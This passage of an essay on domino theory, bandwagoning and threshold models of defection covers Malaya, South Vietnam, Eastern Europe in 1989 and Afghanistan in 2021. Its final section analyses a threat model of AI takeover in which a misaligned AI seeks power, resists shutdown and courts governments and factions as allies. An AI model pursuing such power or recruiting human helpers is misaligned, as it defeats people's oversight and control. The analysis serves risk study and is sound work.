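Walt also contributed a chapter on Southwest Asia to Jervis and Jack Snyder's *Dominoes and Bandwagons*, the 1991 volume that later writers often cite for the finding that cascades are rare. The volume concluded that American leaders had exaggerated the danger. It found that states usually balanced against threats, and that defeats in unimportant places rarely had the sweeping effects on allies and adversaries that officials predicted. It did not conclude that dominoes never fall or estimate how often they do.

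The evidence was historical case studies. Some chapters examined how states chose sides, and others examined what Soviet observers learned from American defeats, which Hopf later studied in his own book. Case studies can show why a government acted, which statistical comparisons usually cannot. But the editors did not choose the cases at random, so the share of chapters in which dominoes did not fall cannot be treated as a general rate. Walt's chapter also covers the same region as his article, so the two should not count as separate confirmations.

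In *Dominoes and Bandwagons*, Jervis expected strong balancing, whereas Deborah Welch Larson expected many weak governments to bandwagon. All the contributors used Walt's definition of bandwagoning, as Schweller points out, so Larson and Walt disagreed about how governments behave, not about what the term means. The book also examines why officials were so alarmed, and whether their fear was a rational response, as Douglas Macdonald largely thought, a psychological reaction or a tactic in domestic politics.

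Jack Snyder observed in his introduction that most defenders of distant commitments have feared falling dominoes, and that "most rising challengers have anticipated bandwagon effects". Both sides in a conflict can therefore make the same mistake. Japan's leaders expected their alliance with Germany and Italy to deter the United States, but it made the Americans more determined to resist Japan. An aggressor's expectation that other states will give in makes war more likely, whether or not they do.

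### States that join for gain

Schweller objects mainly to Walt's choice of cases. Walt selected states that faced threats, so his sample will include few that join a conqueror for profit. Schweller compares these states to people in a burning house, an image from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers. Nearly everyone in the house will run for the exit, but we learn little from this about what people usually want.

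The choice of cases can change how common bandwagoning appears to be. Suppose governments in a region make 80 alliances under threat, 8 of them with the threatening power, and 40 for gain, 30 with the expanding power. A study of only the alliances made under threat would find a bandwagoning rate of 10 percent, while a study of all 120 would find a rate of 32 percent.

Schweller gives historical examples of the missing cases. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France bought off most of the powers that had opposed him. He promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and some territory, and Sweden abandoned what was left of an alliance against France. Napoleon enlarged Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg at the expense of smaller German states, and they joined him willingly.

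Schweller proposes replacing Walt's theory with one based on what states want. Let *x* be how much a state will sacrifice to gain something new and *y* how much it will sacrifice to keep what it has. If *x* is less than *y*, the state is broadly satisfied, and if *x* is greater, it wants change. "Lions" are strong satisfied states that will fight to defend the existing order. "Lambs" will sacrifice little either to defend or to extend what they have, so they often appease threats or keep out of the way. "Jackals" want limited gains and follow a stronger aggressor, while "wolves" are the aggressors with unlimited aims. A cascade is more likely in a region full of jackals and lambs.

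This helps to identify which countries the United States had reason to worry about during the Cold War. A government in Bangkok or Manila had little to gain from a communist victory, and most rewards Hanoi could offer were worth less than American aid and trade. Sukarno's Indonesia wanted to change the regional order, so it was a more plausible defector than one would expect from its distance from Vietnam.

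Schweller also thinks that states joined the communist bloc because they saw it as the wave of the future. He writes that the Soviet success with *Sputnik*, the first artificial satellite, caused more dominoes to fall than Soviet military pressure ever could, but he does not name a country that changed sides because of *Sputnik*. He has much stronger evidence that states bandwagon to gain territory than that they do so to follow a fashionable ideology.

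Walt and Schweller disagree less than their definitions suggest. Walt himself named a share of the spoils as one motive for bandwagoning. Schweller finds Walt's theory convincing as an account of how threatened states behave, but objects to treating it as a theory of all alliances. The domino theory predicted that frightened countries would give in, so Walt chose the right cases for testing it. His results are less relevant to the claim that success attracts opportunists.

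Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all gained followers as they won, but Schweller argues that they also created the coalitions that destroyed them. Napoleon's own coalition broke up after he attacked his allies, and Hitler invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States when both were staying out of the war against him. If Schweller is right, balancing eventually prevailed partly because the aggressors made mistakes, and a more patient conqueror might have kept the cascade of followers going.

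### Weak rulers and slow democracies

Larson measures a state's strength partly by whether its people accept its rulers and institutions as legitimate. A ruler without that acceptance may gain a lot by joining a hostile power, which may stop supporting rebels, help to undermine the ruler's rivals and provide money. The regime may also gain what Larson calls "an aura of invincibility" from that power's victories. Two governments facing the same foreign army may therefore choose differently because only one is secure at home, and Larson argues that Walt's theory cannot explain such differences.

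The political scientist Steven David extended the argument with a theory he called omnibalancing. He wrote that Third World leaders balance against all the threats to their survival, and that the most dangerous one is often a domestic rival or a rebellion. They may appease a hostile foreign power so they can deal with enemies at home. His cases include Ethiopia's move towards Moscow and Egypt's towards Washington in the 1970s.

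Schweller reports two replies from Walt. First, Walt's definition of power includes political cohesion, so a state with an unstable government is weak and his theory already expects it to bandwagon more often. Second, if a leader's main enemy is at home, joining a foreign power to defeat that enemy is still balancing against the greatest threat.

The replies protect the theory, but they offer little reassurance to an official who fears losing allies. If a ruler joins Moscow to crush his domestic rivals, Washington has lost an ally whatever scholars call his motive. Larson's argument also fits several of the countries that fell in 1975 better than a comparison of armies does. But weak Third World governments realigned in both directions, so their weakness gives little reason to expect a chain of defections to Moscow. Somalia, for example, had been Moscow's ally in the Horn of Africa but turned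 to the United States after the Soviet Union backed Ethiopia against it.

Robert Kaufman's criticism of Walt's theory concerns strong states, especially democracies. He argues that public opinion and the need for consent delay and dilute their response to a threat. Kaufman writes that Hitler had given "ample warning" of his aims, so Europe in the 1930s should have been an easy case for the theory. Yet Britain and France appeased Germany for years. Walt answered that both countries acted vigorously once Hitler's aims were clear.

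This is a fair defence of the claim that states balance against threats they recognise, but a weaker defence of the claim that balancing protects countries from aggression. Germany had annexed Austria in March 1938, and Czechoslovakia had lost its army and fortifications before Britain gave Poland a guarantee. Late balancing still counts as balancing in a table of alliances, but it does not help the countries that have already fallen. Glenn Snyder thinks the diplomacy of the 1930s does not support Walt's thesis, though he adds that the decade was hardly typical.

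Studies of longer periods also give mixed results. In a 2005 article, Jack Levy and William Thompson examined five centuries of great-power alliances in Europe and found that states usually balanced against a leading land power only when its share of military strength was very large. In 2007, William Wohlforth and colleagues studied eight international systems spanning more than two thousand years and found no general tendency towards a balance. Rome, for instance, absorbed its rivals without meeting a coalition strong enough to stop it. Walt's finding may therefore apply better to modern states with rich allies than to states in general.

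In this century, too, few governments in Asia and Europe have bandwagoned with a rising China or Russia, according to Motin's *Bandwagoning in International Relations*. He partly blames the exceptions, such as Belarus and Myanmar, on American pressure for democracy and human rights, according to a review by E-International Relations. Walt might say that these governments were balancing if they feared Washington more than Moscow or Beijing.

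### How much political change spreads between neighbours

The most direct statistical test of whether dominoes fall from one country to the next measures changes in government rather than alliances. In *The Democratic Domino Theory* (2009), Leeson and Dean asked how much a country's level of democracy rises or falls when its neighbours' levels do. The Iraq war had made the question more important because President George W. Bush had argued that a free Iraq would help democratise the Middle East.

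They used a scale that runs from −10 for total autocracy to +10 for total democracy. Their samples covered up to about 130 countries between 1850 and 2000, and they measured changes over four-year periods. In simplified form, one of their two models is:

Change in a country = *ρ* × average change among its neighbours + effect of its earlier level + other influences

The coefficient *ρ* is the rate of spread. If *ρ* were 1, a country would match every extra point of change among its neighbours, and if it were 0, their changes would have no effect. The second model tests whether unexplained changes in one country also appear next door. Leeson and Dean ran both models with and without controls for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected the whole world in a given period.

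| Period | Spread without these controls | Spread with these controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1851–2001 | 8–11% | 1–5% |
| 1901–2001 | 11% | 5–12% |
| 1951–2001 | 11–14% | 5–10% |
| 1991–2001 | 10–17% | −2–4% |

The overall estimate is a spread of about 11 percent. Political change does cross borders, but the estimate is usually much smaller with controls. Some of the apparent spread probably came from common shocks such as world wars and global recessions. The controls do not remove regional shocks, so even the lower estimates may include some change that did not spread between neighbours.

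A country's other neighbours also dilute the effect. Thailand borders Burma, Laos, Cambodia and Malaysia. If Laos and Cambodia each fell by 10 points and the other two stayed the same, the average change among Thailand's neighbours would be 5 points. At a rate of 11 percent, Thailand's score would fall by just over half a point on a 21-point scale. The score of the next country along would hardly change. Leeson and Dean make a similar calculation for North America. If the United States had become as undemocratic as Iran, Canada's score would have fallen by about 0.8 and Mexico's by about 0.3.

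Brinks and Coppedge, in *Diffusion Is No Illusion*, give more weight to neighbours' influence. They studied the years from 1972 to 1996 and found that countries tended to change their regimes to match the average level of democracy around them. The two results are compatible because neighbours can exert a steady but slow pull. A dictatorship surrounded by old democracies may democratise decades after they did, which is much slower than the domino theory suggests. *Comparing the Spread of Capitalism and Democracy* applied Leeson and Dean's method to economic policy and found a similarly modest rate of spread.

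Leeson and Dean make clear that they are not measuring the spread of communism. A country's democracy score may barely change when a communist government replaces a military dictatorship, so their method would miss much of what Eisenhower feared. It also leaves out changes of alliance that don't alter the political system.

An average of 11 percent can mean that every country moves slightly whenever its neighbours do, or that 11 countries in 100 copy their neighbours completely while the other 89 ignore them. In the second case, cascades would be occasional but severe, and Eastern Europe in 1989 suggests that the real world is at least partly like that. A low average is therefore good evidence against expecting a cascade after any particular fall, but it does not measure how severe the rare ones are.

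### What remains of the claim that cascades are rare

States sometimes join a power because it is winning. Eastern European governments did so in 1940, and Louis XIV and Napoleon attracted many followers, so it is wrong to claim that this almost never happens. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a government will usually resist or hedge when a neighbour falls if it rules its country effectively, has an available ally and stands to gain little from the aggressor. Most of the countries on the American lists met these conditions, which is why the forecasts for Japan, Turkey and Thailand were so inaccurate.

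The conditions also help to explain how a cascade can be rare yet hard to stop. Each country that changes sides leaves the rest with one fewer ally and makes the war look closer to being decided. Suppose five states could join the aggressor in turn, and the chances that each will join, if all those before it have, are 10, 25, 45, 70 and 90 percent. At the outset, the chance that all five will join is only 0.7 percent, but once the first two have joined, it is 28 percent. Cascades would therefore be rare across many such regions, even though people in the third country would have good reason to worry once the first two had joined.

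Help therefore does the most good when it ensures that a capable state has allies early on. After 1975, China and the United States both supported Thailand in this way, the United States at much lower cost than in Vietnam. A guarantee is less useful to a government that its own soldiers and officials are unwilling to defend, because a foreign ally cannot easily secure their loyalty.

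## When soldiers and citizens changed sides: Malaya, South Vietnam, Eastern Europe and Afghanistan

American and British officials doubted the loyalty of peoples as well as governments. Ngoei finds that they expected the roughly ten million ethnic Chinese in Southeast Asia to serve Beijing readily. Western leaders had long suspected that these people remained "racially, culturally and politically…bound to the mother country". They also remembered Japan's fifth columns, the hidden supporters who had helped its armies in 1941 and 1942, and thought that millions of Chinese would be even more dangerous.

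The fear had some basis. After winning the civil war in 1949, the Chinese Communist Party formally resolved to expand communist influence through Chinese communities abroad. According to Ngoei's chapter in Nguyen and Asselin, American intelligence found the party courting ethnic Chinese throughout the region in 1950, even in Burma, where few of them lived.

### The mass defection that did not come

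Malaya was the most likely place for such a defection. The Malayan Communist Party, which was almost 95 percent Chinese, took up arms against British rule in June 1948. It had led the resistance to Japan, so many Chinese saw its fighters as heroes. The Second World War had also driven about half a million Chinese into makeshift homes around the jungle, where guerrillas could get food and recruits from them. Stubbs notes in *Debating the Malayan Emergency* that historians generally agree the government was losing the initiative by early 1950. Communists had also just won in China, so anyone who wanted to join the winning side had good reason to defect then.

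Few people in Malaya changed sides. EHM's *The Emergency 1948–1960*, an article on a Malaysian history site, puts the guerrillas at 7,000 to 8,000 at the war's peak, with up to a million sympathisers. More than 90 percent of both groups were Chinese. Malaya had about two million Chinese, so fewer than one in 250 was a guerrilla, while nearly half may have sympathised with the revolt. But sympathy could mean very little. A rubber tapper could dislike British rule and leave rice for the guerrillas, sometimes under threat, without going over to Beijing.

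Many Chinese in the region welcomed the communist victory in China as a national triumph after a century of humiliation, but their homes and businesses were in the region, where some families had lived for centuries. Wealthier Chinese in Malaya expected the communists to treat them as class enemies. The guerrillas also attacked labour contractors, strike breakers and supporters of the Chinese Nationalists. Nor did the guerrillas look certain to win. Beijing offered them encouragement but little material help. *Iron Claws on Malaya* (Hack, 1999) points out that Malays made up nearly half the population, and that most of them opposed the revolt because the guerrilla army was mostly Chinese.

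The authorities treated rural Chinese as potential enemies anyway. In December 1948 a patrol of Scots Guards near Batang Kali detained a group of rubber tappers and their families, staged mock executions to make them talk, and then shot 24 unarmed men. In 1949 the government emptied 16 rural areas and detained their inhabitants. Over the whole conflict it held tens of thousands of people without trial and deported 29,287 Chinese, more than 1 percent of the country's Chinese population.

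It also moved about 573,000 people, most of them Chinese, into 480 guarded settlements called New Villages. That was more than 70 people for every guerrilla. BiblioAsia's *Civilians in the Crossfire* reports that officials gave no warning before a move because they feared people would disappear into the jungle, and that in some places nobody could keep more than a week's supply of rice. Many early sites flooded and had few taps and too little farmland. Conditions slowly improved as schools and clinics opened, and in 1952 the government extended citizenship to most people born in Malaya who had a parent born there.

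Resettlement might explain why the defection did not happen, but historians disagree about how well it worked. Hack argues that it broke the revolt by 1952, mainly by giving the government control over people and food. Stubbs collects evidence that it was failing in 1951, when many sites lacked barbed wire and lighting. The official historian, Anthony Short, wrote that the guerrillas' only difficulty was having to walk further for supplies. If Stubbs is right, villagers could still have joined the guerrillas in large numbers but did not. If Hack is right, the guerrillas had depended on villagers for food, but that does not show that those villagers would have fought for China. Thailand's government harassed its own large Chinese minority but did not put it behind wire, and no mass rising for Beijing followed.

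More defections went the other way, from the guerrillas to the government. Surrenders made up about a fifth of the guerrillas' yearly losses, then rose sharply from 1957. The police persuaded some of those who surrendered to work against their former comrades. Osman China, a communist propaganda expert who surrendered in early 1955, signed a leaflet urging others to do the same.

### South Vietnam in March and April 1975

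In 1972 the South Vietnamese army stopped a North Vietnamese offensive with the help of massive American bombing. Three years later the army disintegrated in seven weeks.

North Vietnamese troops attacked Ban Me Thuot, a town in the central highlands, on 10 March 1975 and took it within two days. On 14 March President Nguyen Van Thieu decided to abandon most of the highlands, and the retreat became a rout. He also ordered troops south from the five northernmost provinces, known as I Corps. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Fall of I Corps* describes how refugees clogged the main coastal highway while five North Vietnamese divisions advanced and cut it. Hue fell on 25 March and Da Nang, the country's second-largest city, on 29 March. Saigon surrendered a month later.

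The North Vietnamese had strong forces with tanks and artillery, so they would have taken some of these places even from troops who fought well. But many South Vietnamese units broke up before they were defeated. Time's *Viet Nam*, written that spring, reported that government forces in two coastal cities "simply evaporated". The troops who fled Ban Me Thuot left behind 3,200 tons of ammunition and 10,000 tons of rice. In the far north, one of the army's best regional units lost 15 percent of its men to desertion just before the attack on Hue.

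Thieu's sudden orders left no time for an orderly withdrawal. Many soldiers' families lived near their bases, and men left their units to get their families to safety. *The Fall of South Vietnam* (Hosmer, Kellen and Jenkins, 1978) records the views of 27 former officers and officials who had escaped. They said the American withdrawal and cuts in aid had made defeat inevitable, but they also blamed their own leaders' indecision and commanders who deserted their troops. General Cao Van Vien, the last head of the joint general staff, who later wrote *The Final Collapse*, left the country two days before Saigon surrendered.

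Exiled generals had an obvious motive to blame Washington, but the American Defense Attache Office in Saigon reached a similar verdict in its final assessment. Its chief, Major General H. D. Smith, wrote that "we simply did not carry out our part of the bargain" made in the 1973 Paris peace agreement.

Parts of the army held together. At Xuan Loc, east of Saigon, the 18th Division held off a much larger force for almost two weeks in April, after the northern half of the country had fallen. Its commander, General Le Minh Dao, had stayed with his men.

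### How one person's choice affects the next

A soldier who would have fought in February might desert in March without having changed his opinion of either side. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explains such behaviour with a threshold, the number of others who must act before a given person will. At that point, the person begins to gain more than they lose by acting. The first soldier to desert risks a firing squad, but once a thousand have gone, deserting carries little risk and staying may be more dangerous.

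Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square who might riot. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

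If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks the window, but the riot ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Newspapers would report the first event as a riot by a crowd of radicals and the second as the work of one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter therefore warns against judging people's motives from what the crowd does.

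The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

If 60 percent have joined by the second step, everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or lower will have joined by the third. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because nobody still waiting has seen enough others join.

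Granovetter also considers a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about four people riot, but if it is 13, all 100 eventually join. The average person is no more willing to riot in the second crowd, but a few more people have very low thresholds, and they set off the rest.

A crowd with a lower average threshold can even be less likely to riot. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, they are all eager, but nobody goes first. In *Threshold Models Revised*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) contrast this crowd with the one whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, which riots in full despite an average of 49.5. They also find that a little randomness in people's behaviour makes the result less sensitive to small differences between crowds. In the riot that stopped at one person, either of the two people with threshold 2 might act early,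 perhaps from anger or by misjudging the numbers. The other would then join, and everyone else would follow. A single gap in the thresholds may therefore delay a collapse without preventing it.

The threshold model shows how a small difference can decide whether an army holds, but it is much less useful for prediction. Nobody can measure soldiers' thresholds before a battle, and someone who knows the outcome can always find thresholds that would have produced it. Soldiers in different towns also cannot count how many others have deserted. They act on what they hear, so a false rumour can have the same effect as a real desertion.

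### Eastern Europe in 1989

Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in the second half of 1989. Schweller quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who in 1990 called these upheavals "the only widespread domino effect on record". The rush to join Hitler's Axis in 1940 and 1941 may also count as one, although those governments were responding to a conqueror, while in 1989 citizens turned on their own rulers.

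| Country | Main events of 1989 |
|---|---|
| Poland | The opposition movement Solidarity wins almost every seat open to it on 4 June; a non-communist becomes prime minister in August |
| Hungary | Border guards begin removing the fence with Austria in May; the government lets East Germans leave through it in September; the ruling party dissolves itself in October |
| East Germany | About 70,000 people march in Leipzig on 9 October and the police do not shoot; the party leader, Erich Honecker, resigns on 18 October; the Berlin Wall opens on 9 November |
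| Bulgaria | The party removes its leader of 35 years, Todor Zhivkov, on 10 November |
| Czechoslovakia | Police beat student marchers on 17 November; the party leadership resigns a week later; the dissident Václav Havel becomes president on 29 December |
| Romania | Protests begin in Timișoara in mid-December; the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, flees on 22 December; soldiers execute him on 25 December |

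Change came faster as 1989 went on. In November, the historian Timothy Garton Ash suggested to Havel that it had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary and ten weeks in East Germany, and might take ten days in Czechoslovakia.

Much of the collapse in Eastern Europe came from a shock common to its governments. Soviet troops had crushed revolts in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had made it fairly clear that they would not do so again. This simultaneously weakened all the governments that depended on those troops. Several might have fallen within a few years even if their citizens had paid no attention to neighbouring countries.

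But events in one country also brought change in the next. When Hungary opened its border, tens of thousands of East Germans left through it, and those who stayed began demonstrating in larger numbers. Romania is the best evidence of contagion because Soviet troops had left in 1958 and Ceaușescu had long kept his distance from Moscow. The loss of Soviet protection therefore explains less of his fall, and the example of five neighbouring regimes giving way probably explains more. But the case is disputed, and *Uncivil Society* notes that people often call Romania's upheaval a coup or a stolen revolution.

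Almost nobody had expected the collapse, including the dissidents. The economist Timur Kuran had just proposed a reason in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), which describes "preference falsification", or hiding one's real view under pressure. People who come to dislike their government tend to conceal it while the opposition looks weak. Havel's best-known example was a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his shop window to avoid trouble. His neighbours conclude from it that he supports the government, or at least won't oppose it, so they put up slogans of their own.

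Kuran explained where these thresholds come from in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, saying that people find it a burden to hide their views and dislike doing so. Someone will speak out when the discomfort of pretending outweighs the danger of being honest, and the danger falls as more people speak. A person who hates the regime therefore has a lower threshold than one who merely dislikes it. If prices rise or a scandal breaks, many thresholds may fall without anyone's public behaviour changing. The regime then looks as strong as before, but an incident that would once have brought out ten people can now bring out ten thousand. The Leipzig crowd grew from about 70,000 to more than 100,000 in a week.

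Such a collapse is hard for anyone to foresee. People lie to pollsters and the secret police, and officials who hear only praise misjudge their own position. Citizens know their own opinions but not how many others share them. After the collapse, people face pressure to denounce the regime rather than praise it, and former loyalists say they had always opposed it, which makes its fall look inevitable in hindsight.

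Kuran's theory is hard to use as a warning, because a country can look calm whether its people secretly oppose the government or are reasonably content. Hidden discontent is also not enough to bring down a government. On 3 and 4 June 1989, Chinese troops killed hundreds of protesters or more in Beijing, which made speaking out more dangerous, and the Communist Party stayed in power. In Leipzig the danger fell because the police did not shoot.

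### Afghanistan in 2021

On 14 April 2021 President Biden announced that all American forces would leave Afghanistan. Four months later the Taliban held Kabul. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said nobody had foreseen that the Afghan army and government would collapse "in 11 days". The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces* argues that this misdescribes what happened, because the countryside had been falling for months. It takes these counts of districts from the Long War Journal, an American publication:

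| Date in 2021 | Taliban control | Government control | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | 77 | 129 | 194 |
| Mid-June | 104 | 94 | 201 |
| Mid-July | 216 | 73 | 118 |

The Taliban gained 27 districts in the first two months and 112 in the third. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August. Within ten days the Taliban held 33 of the 34 capitals, and President Ashraf Ghani fled on 15 August. Panjshir, the last province, held out until 6 September.

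Afghan soldiers and police began negotiating surrenders almost as soon as American troops started leaving in May. In Laghman province, the Taliban surrounded seven outposts and sent village elders to tell the men that no reinforcements were coming. After about ten days of talks, at least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons and went free. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by SIGAR, the American government's watchdog on Afghan spending, describes similar deals across the country, in which Taliban commanders repeatedly telephoned officers and sometimes pressured their families.

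A former senior official's account to SIGAR closely fits the threshold model. The Taliban falsely told local police that Washington had already agreed to hand over their district, and offered them forgiveness and 5,000 afghanis, about $60, for the journey home. The police, who had gone months without pay, left their posts. Soldiers nearby assumed the police had made a deal, feared the Taliban would butcher them, and ran too. In the border town of Spin Boldak, some policemen kept fighting because they knew nothing of a deal, until the Taliban told them through loudspeakers that their commanders had already surrendered.

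Provincial leaders also made bargains. Aybak, the capital of Samangan province, fell without a shot on 9 August after a former member of parliament changed sides with his militia. Three days later, the governor of Ghazni handed over his city in return for safe passage, and government forces arrested him when he reached their territory.

Many Afghan soldiers and police were willing to fight, and President Biden was unfair to them when he said that Afghan forces had lacked the will. Soldiers in one northern district fought for days until their ammunition ran out. Police in Lashkar Gah, in the south, held their headquarters through a 20-day siege. By 15 August six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved, but the 215th Corps fought on for two days after the Afghan president fled, until it received orders to stop.

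American advisers wanted Ghani's government to give up isolated checkpoints and concentrate its troops. According to SIGAR, Ghani resisted, and the analyst Jonathan Schroden said there was a real fear that if the government looked weak, "the dominos would rapidly fall against them". But the checkpoints depended on supplies by air, which ran short as American support ended, and each surrender made the government look weaker than an orderly withdrawal would have. The fear was reasonable, since a cascade was possible, but keeping the checkpoints helped to start one.

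### What the collapses had in common

| | Malaya, 1948–60 | South Vietnam, 1975 | Eastern Europe, 1989 | Afghanistan, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the losing side seem finished? | The government never did | Yes, from late March | Increasingly, from October | In many districts by June, almost everywhere by August |
| Outside support | Britain sent more troops and money | American air power gone, aid cut | Soviet troops would not intervene | American troops, contractors and most air strikes gone |
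| Offers of safety | Government offers to guerrillas | Few that soldiers could rely on | Negotiated transfers of power in several countries | Local deals, often through elders |
| Loyalty to the side that lost ground | Mixed among rural Chinese | Strong in some units, weak in others | Weak, and mostly hidden | Mixed; many police and soldiers felt abandoned |

Four cases cannot show how much each condition mattered, especially since three were chosen because a collapse occurred. Comparing the same country at different times helps. The South Vietnamese army held with American bombing in 1972 and disintegrated without it in 1975. In Afghanistan, Mohammad Najibullah's communist government lasted three years after Soviet troops left in February 1989 because Moscow kept sending money, fuel and weapons. It fell in April 1992, a few months after the aid stopped and soon after Abdul Rashid Dostum,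 one of its main militia commanders, changed sides. Within a few months in 2021, the Afghan army lost the American troops backing it, most of its air support and the contractors who maintained its aircraft.

Outside support gives a soldier the means to fight, but it also affects what he expects his comrades to do. General Sami Sadat, who commanded the 215th Corps, told SIGAR that the average soldier switched to "survival mode" after the United States signed its withdrawal agreement with the Taliban in February 2020. The Taliban were then more than a year from victory, and the United States was still paying Afghan salaries. In Malaya, by contrast, villagers who heard that the communists were winning had good reason to doubt it, because the government at its strongest had up to 40,000 soldiers, 67,000 police and 250,000 part-time guards against a few thousand guerrillas.

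Each lost town makes the belief that the outcome is settled more common and more accurate, so the collapse itself helps to create the belief. Leaders' behaviour therefore has unusual influence. An Afghan squadron commander told SIGAR that he reached Kabul on 14 August with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. When Ghani left the next day, everyone who could fly fled abroad. Some Afghan and American officials think Kabul would not have fallen that day if he had stayed. In February 2022 many Western officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, but President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed and the Ukrainian army fought. Ukraine's army was far more cohesive than Afghanistan's, so his decision explains only part of the difference.

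Offers of safety speed up a collapse because a man who expects to die if he surrenders may as well fight. They worked well in Afghanistan, where soldiers could see that those who surrendered came home alive, although the Taliban later hunted down some of them. South Vietnamese soldiers had much less reason to trust the victors. Many threw away their uniforms and tried to pass as civilians, and the new government later sent hundreds of thousands of people to re-education camps. A cascade can still happen without a believable promise of mercy if running away seems safer than staying.

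Weak loyalty is the easiest condition to assert in hindsight but the hardest to establish in advance. Tens of thousands of Afghan soldiers and police had died fighting the Taliban before 2021, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they never cared who won. SIGAR's evidence points to narrower grievances, such as unpaid wages, commanders chosen for political reasons, and outposts without food or water. Soldiers may prefer their own side but still refuse to die defending a position that their government has stopped supplying.

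### Giving up and helping the winner

Most of the people in these collapses stopped supporting one side without doing anything for the other. South Vietnamese soldiers went to look for their families, East German policemen stood aside, and Afghan troops handed in their rifles and took the bus home. An army can lose a war this way even if its enemy gains no recruits. If two forces of 100 face each other and 90 men on one side go home while 5 join the enemy, the enemy outnumbers those who remain 105 to 5. If those 5 had gone home as well, the enemy would still have outnumbered the rest 100 to 5.

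We can think of each person as having one threshold for giving up and another, usually much higher, for helping the winner. Helping may mean killing former comrades, and it brings punishment if the old side recovers. Some people never reach the second threshold. In August 2021, many Afghan pilots stopped fighting but flew their aircraft to neighbouring countries, which Air University describes as an apparent salvage effort that saved colleagues and relatives and kept the aircraft from the Taliban. Surrender did not necessarily change people's loyalty either. Most of the 5,000 Taliban prisoners released in 2020 had signed pledges not to fight again, and according to press reports most of those who signed broke them.

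Giving up was harder to distinguish from helping the enemy when soldiers abandoned or surrendered weapons and territory, because even those who only wanted to live could help the winner this way. North Vietnam gained the ammunition of the men who fled Ban Me Thuot, although they had not intended to arm it. The Taliban usually demanded weapons in return for safe passage, and each outpost that accepted left the next one more exposed.

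Fewer people actively helped the other side, and their motives varied. On 8 April 1975 a South Vietnamese pilot, Nguyen Thanh Trung, bombed the presidential palace in Saigon. He looked like a defector but had been a secret communist for years. The militia leader in Aybak had armed men to bargain with, as Dostum had in 1992, and could trade the whole town for his own safety or position. In Romania the army turned on Ceaușescu on 22 December, only days after firing on protesters for him. Its generals had reason to fear for themselves if they were still on his side when he fell. In Malaya, the guerrillas who informed on their comrades were in police custody.

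Help is most valuable to the winning side, and most dangerous to give, before the outcome is settled, so many people wait until their help hardly matters. Schweller calls this "piling on" when states do it at the end of a war. In Saigon, people who put on red armbands as the tanks arrived were mocked as "30 April revolutionaries". Such people are hard to count because they may hide their real views (preference falsification). A man who cheers the victors may be as insincere as he was when he cheered the government they overthrew.

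## Whether many people would side with an AI expected to win

Some researchers worry that people might one day side with an AI system for reasons like those that led soldiers and officials to change sides in Saigon and Kabul. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. The main fear is that a very capable one would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.

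The fear of mass defection to such a system combines four claims:

- A misaligned AI tries to take control of much of what people now run.
- Many people come to expect it to succeed.
- Many of them think they would be richer or safer if they helped it.
- Each helper makes other people more likely to help.

The argument requires all four claims to be true, so their probabilities multiply, as they do for a row of dominoes. Someone who thinks each claim is 60 percent likely, given those before it, should give the whole argument a probability of about 13 percent. As with the aid to Greece, a low probability does not settle whether precautions are worthwhile.

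### Who has argued this

Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, came close to this argument in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thought that much of the work of an AI takeover might be done by "human factions trying to navigate things for themselves". He compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The conquistadors were far too few to win alone, but groups that already resented Aztec rule joined them. Most of the people who overthrew the Aztecs were local, and the Spanish later subjugated these allies too.

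Shulman also explained why a government might deal with a misaligned AI. A country that is behind in technology and distrusts its rivals may concede a great deal to catch up. It may also reason that if it refuses, some other government will accept. A cascade could begin this way, because each government would think its own refusal made no difference.

Lukas Gloor had described something similar in a 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his suggestion that an AI might court foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", the kind Schweller would call jackals.

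Gloor's suggestion concerned governments, and Shulman spoke mostly of governments and organised groups. But Shulman also thought that many people might surrender to an AI that threatened their lives. That comes close to mass defection, although people who give in to the same threat are responding to a common shock and need not be following each other's example. He also said that people strongly resist persuasion. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that governments would knowingly bargain with an AI or help it build up its own forces, and hoped that China and Russia would refuse. Shulman replied that an AI could make many arguments to many parties.

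The history of Mexico supports Shulman less than it first appears to. His best example is Tlaxcala, a state that had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spanish in 1519, then allied with them. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spanish out of the Aztec capital, inflicting terrible losses, and offered Tlaxcala peace. A state that wanted to join the winner should have accepted, but Tlaxcala stayed with the Spanish. By Walt's definition, the Tlaxcalans were balancing against the neighbour they feared most. They badly misjudged the Spanish, who eventually took away their independence.

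The example therefore suggests that an AI would find allies among people who feared or hated other people more than they feared the AI. That is a real danger when governments distrust each other as much as the American and Chinese governments do. But the danger depends on human quarrels, and it could exist even if no one expected the AI to win.
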